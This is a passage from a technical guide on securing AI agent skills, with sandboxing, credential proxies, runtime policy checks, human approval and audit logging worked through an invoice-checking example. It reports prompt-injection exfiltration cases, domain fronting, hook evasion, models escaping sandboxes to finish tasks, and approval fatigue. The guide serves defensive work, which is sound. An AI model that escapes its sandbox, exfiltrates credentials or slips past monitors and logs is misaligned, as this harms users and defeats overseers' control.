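| Container with gVisor | gVisor handles most system calls | Almost none for pure calculation; simple system calls about 2 times slower; heavy opening and closing of files up to 10–200 times slower | Unreviewed code, or several customers on one server |
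| Small VM (Firecracker) | A separate kernel | Starts in under 125 milliseconds; less than 5 MiB of extra memory | Code from strangers, or especially sensitive data |

gVisor's weak point matters for invoice-check, which opens hundreds of small files. If it normally spends one second opening and closing them, that second could become anything from ten seconds to more than three minutes. The technical owner should therefore time a real month-end before choosing. The Firecracker figures also flatter VMs a little, because they don't include loading the agent's tools. Docker, which offers free sandboxes that each run in a small VM, describes them as starting "in seconds".

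Cursor chose Seatbelt for Macs because containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and VMs took too long to start and used too much memory (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*). On a server, the choice may depend on the hardware. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, recommends gVisor where the machine can't run VMs of its own.

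The choice of sandbox also depends on who uses the agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three approaches. Code in the claude.ai chat service runs in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code restricts individual programs, because most of its users are developers who can read a command and judge whether to approve an exception. Cowork, which is for general office work, runs code in a VM on the user's computer, because many office workers can't make that judgment. An accountant is more like the typical Cowork user, so the finance department needs a boundary that doesn't rely on the accountant to approve exceptions.

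### Settings for the October report

Even a VM protects very little if somebody attaches the accountant's whole home folder to it. For the October report, the settings might be:

| Limit | Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | October's invoices, read-only | Changing or deleting an invoice |
| Working folder | 100 MB, erased after the run | Leaving copies of bank details behind |
| Output | One empty folder | Overwriting September's report |
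| Network | A proxy that allows only the ledger server | Sending data to a stranger |
| Credentials | None inside; the proxy adds a read-only login | Stealing the login |
| Time | 5 minutes | Running forever |
| Memory and processor | 1 GB and one processor core | Slowing down everything else |
| Processes | 50 | Starting endless copies of itself |

A proxy is a program that receives network requests and passes them on. This one runs outside the sandbox, where the script can't change its rules, and blocks requests to any destination not on its allow list.

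Docker can set most of these limits when it starts a container, but the harness has to enforce the time limit. The right numbers depend on the script. Anthropic's example container has 2 GB of memory and a limit of 100 processes, while OpenSandbox's documentation suggests 256 to 512 processes for light work. The technical owner could measure what a normal run uses and allow about twice that.

When the accountant asks for the report, the harness checks the skill's hash, starts the container and runs the script without the posting option. The script reads the invoices and saves their text in the working folder. It also needs October's ledger entries, but the container has no network connection of its own, so the script sends a request to the proxy. The proxy confirms that the request goes to the ledger server and only reads entries. It then adds the login and returns the answer. After the script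 writes its report, the harness copies it out and deletes the container.

Suppose an attacker has taken over the library that the script uses to read PDFs. The malicious code searches for saved passwords and finds none. It tries to contact the attacker's server, but the proxy blocks the connection. It tries to fill the memory, but the system stops it at 1 GB. The sandbox has kept the data from leaving, but the code can still falsify the report because it has permission to write to it.

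### Keeping credentials out

A sandbox can expose passwords and access keys that nobody meant to put in it. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* warns that an agent, and every program it starts, inherits the access keys stored in the user's environment variables. The harness should therefore start the script with an empty set of environment variables. Project folders also often contain files with passwords or cloud keys, which a script can still read when the folder is read-only.

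Some programs won't start without a key. For these, Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* gives the sandbox a stand-in token, which the proxy replaces with the real key. A thief who copied the stand-in couldn't use it anywhere else. OpenSandbox has a similar feature that, according to *OpenSandbox Credential Vault*, lets an administrator tie each secret to a particular server, type of request and address. The proxy would then add invoice-check's login only to requests that read ledger entries.

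The proxy has to decrypt a request before it can add a login or see what the request does. The proxy built into Claude Code doesn't decrypt requests and checks only the name of the server the script asks for. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that a script could get around this check with domain fronting, in which a request names an allowed site but its encrypted part leads to another site on the same network. A company can install a proxy that decrypts traffic, but then every sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificates. Cloudflare (2026) automates this by creating a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and keeping its private key outside the sandbox.

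### Why files and network need limits together

If invoice-check could read and write any file but had limited network access, it could still get files out by adding a line to the file that the accountant's command line runs when it starts. The next time the accountant opened a terminal, that line would run outside the sandbox, with full network access. If the script could write only to its own folder but had an open internet connection, it could send out everything it could read.

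In an exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste an ordinary-looking prompt into Claude Code. One of the prompt's several setup steps was to read the file with the employee's cloud login and send the contents to an outside server. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the login 24 times. The instruction came from the user, so the model had little basis for flagging it. A sandbox that hid the file or blocked the server would have stopped the theft. A company should want both limits, because either may have a gap.

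Some files inside the working folder need protection too. Git can run small scripts called hooks whenever a developer saves a commit, and these run outside the sandbox. The code editor Zed therefore doesn't let a sandboxed agent even request permission to write to Git's folder. Codex makes that folder and two folders of agent settings read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The Mac policy that Betts and colleagues published protects most of Cursor's settings but leaves the folders of rules, commands and skills writable. Under such a policy, a sandboxed script could edit a skill that the agent loads later, which is another reason to check a skill's hash before every run.

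### What current agents do by default

Codex sandboxes commands by default. On a laptop, they can write only to the current project and temporary folders, and they have no network access. In the cloud version, Codex can use secrets while it installs the project's software, but the system removes them before the agent starts work. Zed's sandbox is also on by default and blocks network access and writing outside the project.

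In Claude Code, the user or an administrator has to turn the sandbox on. Commands can then write only to the working folder and need permission to contact a new site, but they can read nearly every file on the computer. If an accountant turned it on and changed nothing else, invoice-check could still read the payroll folder. An administrator can stop commands from reading the home folder, except for the current project.

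The Claude Code sandbox covers only commands and the programs they start. The agent's own file tools follow separate permission rules, and connectors to other services run directly on the computer. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore advises against relying on this sandbox alone when the agent works unattended. It recommends running all of Claude Code in a container, a VM or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

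OpenAI (2026) describes stricter rules for its own staff, who aren't allowed to run Codex without a sandbox. The agent can contact expected sites but needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and administrators have blocked pastebin.com, where anyone can post text. A company can also prepare a named set of file and network rules, which OpenAI's *Permissions* calls a profile, for each kind of task. The finance department could have one profile for reports and another for posting corrections.

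A company that runs agents on its own servers can use OpenSandbox, which joined the Agentic AI Foundation in October 2026. It provides one interface for creating sandboxes, running commands in them and ending them after a set time. The sandboxes can be ordinary Docker containers, or they can use gVisor, Firecracker or Kata Containers, which give each container its own kernel. The finance department could start with containers and move to VMs later without rewriting everything around them.

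OpenSandbox's protection depends on its settings, though. If an administrator leaves the list of permitted host folders empty, a sandbox can attach any folder on the server. If the administrator sets no access key, anyone who can reach the service can use nearly every function. The documentation recommends blocking all outgoing connections except the necessary ones, but network rules require an extra component and don't work if the sandbox shares the server's network.

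### Fewer interruptions

Sandboxes also save time, because a harness can let an agent run commands inside one without asking permission for each command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Betts and colleagues found that sandboxed agents in Cursor stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

The two companies measured different products and perhaps different things, since an agent can stop for reasons other than a permission prompt. Each also sells the product it measured. Even the smaller reduction would be welcome, and fewer prompts might lead people to read the remaining ones more carefully. Neither figure measures how many attacks a sandbox prevents.

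### What remains exposed when the sandbox works

A sandbox can't protect data from a script that needs it. The invoice-check script has to read October's bank details, so a malicious version could copy them into the report. The report then goes to the model, along with any hostile remark that a supplier wrote on an invoice. If the agent runs outside the sandbox, the limits on the script don't apply to what the agent does next. Isolation also doesn't change what the harness sends to the company that runs the model, so that company receives the report's text if the agent reads it.

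Data can also leave a sandbox through the destinations it permits. Someone outside Anthropic showed that a file in a Cowork user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's servers, which Cowork must contact to work. Anthropic concluded that allowing a site means allowing everything a program can do there, including uploading files to someone else's account.

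Anthropic's fix was a proxy that accepts only the login issued to that VM. Vercel prevents the same trick by substituting the approved login for any that the sandboxed code supplies. For invoice-check, the proxy should also limit what the script can do on the ledger server. If that server has a message page for suppliers, a script with access to the whole site could send one supplier another supplier's prices.

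The hardest case is a permitted action that turns out to be wrong. Suppose the accountant approves a posting run, and invoice-check misreads an invoice for €1,980 as €1,890. It sends a correction to the right server, with the right login, through the proxy. Every limit has worked, but the ledger is now wrong by €90. The proxy could reject corrections above a certain amount, but it can't distinguish a small mistake from a small valid correction. Deleting the container doesn't undo the error, because the ledger is outside it.

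Isolation can also fail. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Anthropic has also seen Claude escape a sandbox because that helped it finish a task. In Anthropic's own products, widely used components such as gVisor and the VM software have held up, and the part that failed in the Cowork case was a proxy Anthropic wrote itself. A company should therefore prefer established components, keep them up to date, and avoid running sandboxes on a machine that holds its most valuable data.

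### Why people switch sandboxes off

People are tempted to turn off a sandbox that stops useful work, and many ordinary commands need access that nobody expects. Betts and colleagues found that Cursor's agent often repeated a blocked command without asking for more access. Its performance improved significantly once each error message included the restriction responsible. An accountant who saw only "connection failed" might reasonably conclude that the sandbox was broken.

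Some tools don't work inside a particular sandbox. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's, so a developer who needs it has to run it outside. On one recent version of Ubuntu Linux, both Claude Code and Codex may need an extra system setting before their sandboxes can start. Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work directly on Windows, although it does work in Windows' Linux environment. If Codex runs inside a container that blocks its sandbox, OpenAI advises turning the sandbox off and relying on the container, which is reasonable if the container is configured properly.

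VMs cause different problems. In the first version of Anthropic's Cowork, the agent ran inside the VM, so users couldn't use the product when the VM failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent outside and left only the code it runs inside, so the agent could still help users fix the problem. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the VM. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A security team that requires live monitoring might reject the VM, even though it isolates code better.

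Betts and colleagues report that a third of requests on supported systems run in Cursor's sandbox. They don't explain why the other two thirds run outside it, so the figure isn't evidence that most users turned the sandbox off. But it means a company can't assume its employees use a sandbox just because their software includes one.

If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, the program by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent can also ask the user for permission to run it outside. Administrators can change both settings to block commands when the sandbox is missing and to stop the agent from requesting exceptions. Employees may still add to the list of folders the sandbox can write to, because Claude Code combines their settings with the company's.

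Anthropic points out that giving a team a standard container is only a convention unless the company also prevents people from running the agent outside it. A company can enforce its choice of sandbox more easily on a server. Kubernetes gives an example of a rule that refuses to create any sandbox that doesn't use gVisor, so a developer who forgot the setting would get an error message instead of running the script unprotected.

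## Who or what decides whether an action goes ahead?

The sandbox has to let invoice-check send corrections to the ledger server, and the server may accept any correction in the right format. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes this weakness in tests of customer-service agents, where a booking tool will cancel a non-refundable ticket if the request is in the right format. The rule against cancelling these tickets exists only in a document that the model has to follow.

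Models often fail to follow written policies. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave an agent an airline's written policy, and 66.3% of the booking changes it attempted broke that policy. Under a looser reading of the clause about customers' confirmation, the share was 36.8%. The model was small and well behind today's best, but even a much lower rate would be too high for changes to a ledger.

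Runtime policy adds a check between the request and the action. An enforcement point intercepts the request and sends its details to a decision point, which compares them with the company's rules and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask a person". The enforcement point then applies that decision. Keeping the two points separate lets a security team maintain one set of rules for many tools.

Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* separates the decision point from enforcement for an email tool. The program that runs the agent submits each email to the decision point and enforces the verdict itself, so a mistake in that program could still let a forbidden email out.

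### Three rules for invoice-check

The finance department might write these rules:

1. The script may read invoices from the month the accountant named.
2. Once the accountant has approved a posting run, the script may post corrections of up to €500. The head of accounts payable must approve each larger one.
3. The script may connect to the ledger server and to no other address.

Three requests then arrive during a posting run for October:

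| Request | What the decision point checks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 1047 | The invoice is from October | Allow |
| Raise the ledger entry for invoice 1047 by €2,400 | The accountant approved the run, but the amount is above €500 | Ask the head of accounts payable |
| Connect to an unknown address | The address isn't the ledger server's | Deny |

If no rule covers a request, it should be denied. The same applies if the decision point crashes or doesn't reply, because otherwise an attacker could get past the rules by overloading it.

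The €500 limit wouldn't catch the €90 misreading or a €2,400 change split into five corrections of €480. A limit on the run's total would stop the split change, but the decision point would need a record of the earlier corrections.

### Where the check can sit

An enforcement point can check only the requests that pass through it. There are four usual places for one:

| Position | What it can check | What it misses |
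|---|---|---|
| Harness hook, a program that the harness runs before each tool call | The tool, its inputs and the conversation | What a script does after it starts |
| Tool gateway, a server between agents and the company's tools | Every call to those tools, from any agent | Local commands, and connections that go around it |
| Operating system | Files, programs and network connections, including a script's | Whether a correction is right, or who asked for it |
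| Target service, such as the ledger server | The exact change and the login behind it | What the agent read or did elsewhere |

The harness starts invoice-check with a single command that names the month and, if needed, the posting option. A hook can check both of these but not the amounts, because the script calculates them after the hook has approved the command. The ledger server, or the proxy in front of it, should therefore enforce the €500 limit. For the same reason, the sandbox's network settings should enforce Rule 3.

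Hooks are still useful because they are easy to add. Apache Magpie documents how to run the same checking program before shell commands in several agents. But the agents don't all report the same events. Gen, a security company, found that an action it could block on one platform was invisible on another. A company that uses several harnesses should test its hooks in each.

### Controls shipped with the harness

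*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, July 2026) examined whether a company could build existing security tools into a harness and give that harness to every developer. Gore added a sandbox, a skill scanner and a hook for shell commands to Pi, an open-source harness, and called the package SHarD, which installs with one command.

Gore ran 23 tests on Claude Code, Codex and Pi, with and without controls. The tests came from a list of agent risks by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. A pass earned one point, and a partial failure earned half a point.

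| Harness | All tests, without controls | All tests, with controls | The 14 tests of the three controls in SHarD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60.9% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Codex | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75% |
| Pi (SHarD when controlled) | 52.3% | 78.3% | 100% |

Gore set out to test whether the controls worked as well in SHarD as in Claude Code, and they did. The tests were designed to show only whether each control functioned at all, so the 100% result doesn't measure resistance to a capable attacker. Only two tests covered the hook. One checked that the agent could create a file, and the other checked that it couldn't delete one.

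The hook compares each shell command with a list of patterns and blocks the two standard commands for deleting files and folders. Gore acknowledges that an agent can bypass the hook by deleting a file another way. A Python script that deletes files, for example, would match neither pattern. The sandbox is there partly to cover this gap.

In one test, Gore asked the agent in unprotected Pi to add a malicious tool server. Pi doesn't support tool servers, but the agent unexpectedly searched the disk, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. A hook in Pi could not have controlled what Claude Code later did with the server, but a sandbox could have kept the agent out of Claude Code's folder.

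Gore left out a fourth control, a filter for hostile text, after the filter triggered in only one of nine relevant tests and wrongly flagged the skill scanner as an attack. The scanner increased skill installation time from under 30 seconds to between about two and eight minutes. That delay is acceptable for an occasional task but would be far too long for a check on every action.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

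Suppose the payroll manager asks the agent to add up October's salaries and then, in the same session, to look up an exchange rate online. Each request is harmless alone, but together they create the lethal trifecta: salaries, an untrusted web page and a way to send data out. A rule against this has to take the session's history into account:

```text
When the agent or a script gets access to the payroll folder:
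    mark the session "payroll"

When the agent or a script requests a connection:
    if the session has the mark "payroll"
    and the address is outside the company: deny
```

Microsoft gives a similar example for its Agent Control Specification, a format for runtime rules. A Slack login is safe for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Microsoft's decision point keeps no history, so the harness has to send the relevant events with every request. If the harness left the payroll folder out of a request, the decision point would allow the connection.

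The rule above marks the session when it gets access to the folder because a hook might not detect a script opening a particular file. This causes some unnecessary refusals. The payroll manager can look up the exchange rate in a new session. But if the first session saved the salaries in an ordinary spreadsheet, the new session could read them without being marked, so any files the first session writes must carry the mark too.

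There is little evidence yet on how many attacks such rules stop. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) includes a tracker for seven dangerous sequences of actions, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding it and sending it out. Switching the tracker off didn't change the results, because the tests presented each action separately.

### Fixed rules or a model as judge

Instead of writing rules for every case, a company can ask a second language model whether each action looks safe. Yang compared both methods on 300 actions, some harmless and some dangerous:

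| Method | Harmless actions that it didn't simply allow | Dangerous actions missed | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple text patterns | 0% | 88.4% | 0.05 milliseconds |
| AgentTrust's 170 rules | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.7 milliseconds |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1.3 seconds |
| The 170 rules, then the judge for anything they didn't block | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1.5 seconds |

The judge missed fewer dangerous actions than the 170 rules but raised more false alarms and took almost 800 times as long. Yang tested a model from December 2024, and a current one might do considerably better. The rules probably did better in this test than they would in a company, because Yang both wrote them and released the test. Still, the combination makes sense for actions that are hard to undo, where a delay of a second or two matters little.

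Fixed rules are also more predictable, because the same request with the same facts always gets the same answer. In one of Gore's tests, an agent recognised a hidden instruction before opening the file, apparently because it had noticed the skill scanner, but it never did so again in similar tests.

Yu and colleagues tested fixed rules against prompt injection. One of their rules for a banking agent allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or had paid before. Attackers achieved their goal in 46.5% of 288 test runs without the rules and in none with them. Each decision took about three millionths of a second. In their airline tests, the average task took 74% longer with a model judge than with the fixed rules, and the number of tasks the agent completed did not differ significantly.

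The payment rule also blocked a legitimate bill, because the recipient's account number appeared only on the bill. It would block a new supplier's first invoice for the same reason. A finance department should probably change the rule's response to unknown account numbers from "deny" to "ask", since someone ought to check them anyway. In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent redirected the attacker's payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allowed.

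Fixed rules can be wrong from the start, particularly if a language model writes them. When Yu and colleagues had a model turn written policies into rules, it converted "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked the two tools needed for authentication. In a test without automatic checks on the rules, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked. The model also drew rules from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that a set of rules can be consistent and still be incorrect or incomplete.

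A judge can cover cases that nobody thought to write a rule for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in daily use. Claude Code allows file reading and edits inside the current project without review, and the judge checks most other actions, including shell commands. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might sway it towards a bad decision, or the output of tools, which might contain an attacker's instructions, for example in a supplier's remark on an invoice.

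A quick first check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower one reconsiders what the first has blocked. Together they wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

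An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used requests that left the target or the possible damage unclear. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the system missed 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 such scenarios. Many of them were file edits inside the project, which are never sent to the judge. The cases were deliberately difficult, so the 81% figure doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary work, but it is a good reason not to keep an important ledger as a spreadsheet in the agent's project folder.

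Sending only risky actions to a judge can limit the delay. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) suggests a fast text classifier for low-risk actions and a language model for deletions, outside connections and similar requests. In its tests, a small language model stopped about 95% of dangerous calls and took half a second. The fast classifier stopped only 8% to 10%, so it would add almost no protection, and fixed rules would be a better first check.

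### What an approver needs to know

Microsoft's *What's New in Agent Skills* (March 2026) describes how an agent can ask a person before it runs a script. When the agent tries to run a script such as invoice-check, it pauses and returns a request containing the function's name and inputs. The deploying company's own application displays the request and sends back an approval or a rejection. If the user declines, the agent is told and can explain the problem or suggest something else.

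By default, the agent also asks before it loads a skill's instructions or reads its reference files. An accountant could therefore face several prompts before the agent starts a simple report. Microsoft lets developers approve chosen tools automatically. Automatic approval makes sense for reading the instructions of a skill the company has already reviewed.

Microsoft's example code prints each request and then approves it without waiting for a person to respond. This is reasonable in a demonstration, but if a developer copied the code into a real application, it would approve every request.

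For a posting run, the function's name and inputs aren't enough. They would tell the accountant that the script is about to post October's corrections, but not which corrections. The technical owner should split the work in two. The script first prepares a list of corrections without posting them, and a second step posts exactly that list after approval. For the large correction, the head of accounts payable might get this:

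```text
Requested by:  the accountant, through finance-agent-07
Skill:         invoice-check 2.3.0
Change:        invoice 1047, from €12,400 to €14,800
Reason:        the ledger differs from the total on the invoice
Evidence:      invoice 1047, page 2
Valid for:     this correction only, until 17:00 today
```

The application should fill in these fields from the prepared list and the original invoice. If the model wrote the description instead, a supplier's hidden instruction could lead it to write something reassuring. The approval must also apply only to this exact change, so a different amount requires a new request.

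A draft specification by limecloud recommends giving approvers more options than yes or no for high-risk actions, including approving once, changing the request and asking for more information. Asking for more information would be useful here, because an approver who can't find page 2 might otherwise approve the correction just to get it off the screen.

### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's first article on auto mode, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most commands are harmless.

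In a more worrying experiment from the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while Anthropic's judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also got worse with practice, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

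The testers weren't working on their own projects and risked little, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also sells the judge that did better. But neither fact easily explains the decline during a session, which fits the usual account of approval fatigue, in which people who get too many prompts stop reading them.

Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Among command-line users, 43% have approved whole programming languages in advance, which lets the agent run almost anything without asking.

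Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may be because plans need changing more often than commands do. Even so, it is probably better to show an accountant one list of corrections than sixty separate commands.

A company should therefore require approval only for actions that are rare, serious and possible for the approver to judge. Large ledger corrections and changes to a supplier's bank details qualify, but reading an invoice doesn't. If a posting run has sixty corrections and four exceed €500, the rules above require one approval for the run and one for each of the four large corrections.

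Some actions should be blocked without asking a person for approval. Anthropic's judge never approves sending code or secrets to an outsider, even when the user asks for it. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Rule 3 likewise returns "deny", because an accountant has no good way to judge an unfamiliar address.

When a judge blocks several actions in a row, a person should find out why. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three consecutive blocks or twenty in one session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

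### The Agent Control Standard

Each harness has its own kind of hook, so a company that uses three harnesses may have to write its rules three times. The Agent Control Standard is meant to prevent this. Its developers released it in May 2026 as a vendor-neutral open-source project, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced in September that they had donated it to OWASP.

The Agent Control Standard's draft text for version 0.1.0 specifies the messages that an agent exchanges with a separate "Guardian Agent", which decides whether an action goes ahead. The guardian can be an ordinary program that applies fixed rules. The draft defines 16 points where the agent can consult it. Systems that follow the standard must cover at least the start and end of a session, the user's message or other trigger, each tool request and its result, and the agent's reply.

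The guardian can return "allow", "deny", "modify", "ask" or "defer". With "modify", it could remove the posting option from a request and let the report go ahead. Each session also has a hash-linked history that the agent can only add to. The guardian can base rules like the payroll one on this history.

Optional parts cover signatures, records of where data came from, and an inventory of the agent's models, tools and other components. The inventory has no separate category for skills, so a company would still need its own registry.

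The standard doesn't specify which actions a company should allow. It also can't make a harness hook detect what a script does while it runs, so the guardian would have that information only if something reported the script's own requests. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated ACS, is a separate project with eight checkpoints and a different set of answers.

The Agent Control Standard is also at an early stage. Its roadmap schedules a sample guardian program for version 1 and support for "deny" and "modify" in two common agent protocols for version 3. A company choosing a harness now can still use the list of 16 moments as a checklist and ask the vendor at which of them the company's own rules could stop an action.

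## What has to be recorded when a script runs?

In January, the company's auditor asks why the ledger entry for invoice 1047 rose by €2,400 in November. To answer, the finance department needs a record of who asked for the change, which agent made it and exactly which version of the script ran. The record must also include the script's inputs and permissions, what the script changed, who or what allowed the change, and how the run ended. Chat histories and error messages contain some of this, but somebody would have to search for it. A structured log stores each item in its own field, where a program can find it.

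The record of one posting run might look like this:

```text
time:          2026-11-04 15:20:07 UTC
trace:         5be2a9
user:          accountant-12
agent:         finance-agent-07
skill:         invoice-check 2.3.0
content hash:  7d41c0
inputs:        month 2026-10, posting on
permissions:   read October invoices and ledger; change October amounts
changed:       60 ledger entries (change list 311)
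allowed by:    accountant-12 (the run); ap-head (4 large corrections)
result:        60 posted, 0 refused, exit code 0
```

The technical owner can use the content hash, rather than the version label, to find the exact files in the repository. If the agent wrote the script during the task, no approved copy exists, so the harness also has to save the script's full text. The record lists the permissions in force during the run, since somebody may have changed them by January. The change list gives the old and new amount for each correction, which anyone reversing the run will also need. An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends. Zero normally means that the program reported no error, but a run that posted €1,890 instead of €1,980 would also return zero.

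### Linking the steps

One request leaves records in several places. The harness therefore creates a trace identifier when the request arrives and attaches it to every later step:

```text
trace 5be2a9
  request: post October's corrections
    model step: call invoice-check with posting on
      script: process 4410 starts
        system call: open invoice 1047
        system call: connect to the ledger server
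```

Each step also has its own identifier and the identifier of the step that started it, so a program can rebuild the tree. The harness can pass the trace identifier to the script in an environment variable. If it otherwise starts scripts with no environment variables, it has to add this one. The script can then include the identifier in its requests to the ledger server. The operating system doesn't track traces, so a monitoring program has to use the script's process number to connect the last two lines to the script.

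The main effort to standardise such records is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose format many monitoring products accept. Its conventions for generative AI set common names for the fields and steps. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), they cover operations such as starting an agent, planning, and running a tool. They also cover passing a trace across the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools.

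The conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang found no official release there as of 21 August. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reported on 4 December that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", which means that field names can change. Vendors are adopting the conventions anyway. Anthropic, for example, added OpenTelemetry trace export for Claude agents in October, as a public beta (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). A trace contains only the steps the harness or framework reports, and OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) acknowledges that adding this reporting to each new framework takes substantial engineering time.

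A company shouldn't rely on ordinary traces as its audit log. By default, the conventions leave out prompts and tool inputs, so a trace of the posting run could omit the month and the posting option. This default is reasonable because, as Holloran explains, prompts contain personal data and can exceed size limits, and monitoring systems often have looser access controls than databases. Monitoring systems may also keep only a sample of traces, which is enough to find slow requests, but the trace an auditor needs may be missing. The company should write a complete audit record for every run, with the few inputs that matter, and include the trace identifier to link it to the more detailed trace.

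### Why the agent's own account is not enough

If the accountant asks the agent what it did, the model writes an answer from the text in its context, and the answer may be wrong. The harness's log is better evidence, but it can be incomplete. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Language models assessed the frameworks, but two models from different vendors agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts.

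This causes errors even when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls, prompts the model to send just one, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies in 19 of the 28 runs in one set. Each record looked complete, and Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second log outside the harness.

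For invoice-check, three other logs can serve this purpose. The operating system can record which programs the script started and which files it opened. The proxy can record each request to the ledger server, and the server can record each change and the login used to make it. Suppose the harness's log has 60 corrections, but the proxy and the server both have 61. The harness may have dropped an entry, the script may have posted a correction that the harness didn't detect, or a person may have used the agent's login. The mismatch doesn't show which of these happened, but it gives someone a reason to investigate.

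Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a similar invented case, in which a firm claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the approval server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no approval, so the claim is false. For another email, the server's log has been lost. Zhao classifies that case as undecidable because the email may have been approved even though no record survives.

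An auditor can disprove the firm's claim with one well-documented exception, but needs an independent record of every such email to confirm it. The same would apply if the finance department claimed that the head of accounts payable approves every correction above €500. The application that collects the approvals should therefore write its own log, outside the agent's control, with the invoice and exact amount in each entry. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard on agent authorisation omits such details from its minimum list of audit fields.

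Of the three, only the operating system's log covers what the script does on the laptop itself. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that keeps such a log using eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs in the kernel. The tool records system calls and the agent's traffic with the model, then links the two through process numbers, timing and matching text such as file names. On three coding tasks, it slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9%.

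Comparing logs works well in tests. Dai and colleagues kept an outside log of model traffic, program launches and file changes, and altered 66 harness records by adding, removing or changing one item in each. A program using rules they had fixed in advance found 64 of the alterations. In 84 unaltered records, it reported no invented or rewritten items but found SWE-agent's missing replies in 15. In a further test, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model or the log received it. The operating system's record of the exit code revealed the change in all 11 cases.

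The tests used short coding tasks. A model with access to the rules got 35 false entries past them by copying genuine sentences from elsewhere in the record, until the researchers tightened the rule that allowed this. The comparison is easier for a finance department because each correction has an invoice number and an amount.

### Detecting changes to the log

Someone who wanted to hide the €2,400 correction could edit the log afterwards. A hash chain makes this detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, calculates it like this:

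entry's hash = SHA-256(previous hash, entry number, entry's fields)

Three entries from the posting run might have these shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accountant approves the run | 000000 | 3fa9d2 |
| 2 | Invoice 1047 raised by €2,400 | 3fa9d2 | b80e17 |
| 3 | Run ends, 60 corrections posted | b80e17 | 61c4aa |

Suppose somebody changes €2,400 to €400 in entry 2, which would put the correction below the approval limit. A program checking the chain recalculates the entry's hash, gets c95f03 instead of b80e17, and reports a mismatch in entry 2. If they also replace the stored hash with c95f03, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 still contains b80e17 as its previous hash. To hide the change, they have to rewrite entry 3 and every entry after it.

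A program can do that in moments, and the rewritten chain will pass every check. The only sign of the change is that the latest hash is no longer 61c4aa. The company therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash where neither the agent nor anyone who can edit the log can change it. *aiAuthZ* suggests storage that locks files against changes, or a public log that only accepts additions. If the company saves the hash once an hour, someone could still rewrite entries added since the last save, so it makes sense to save it immediately after each posting run.

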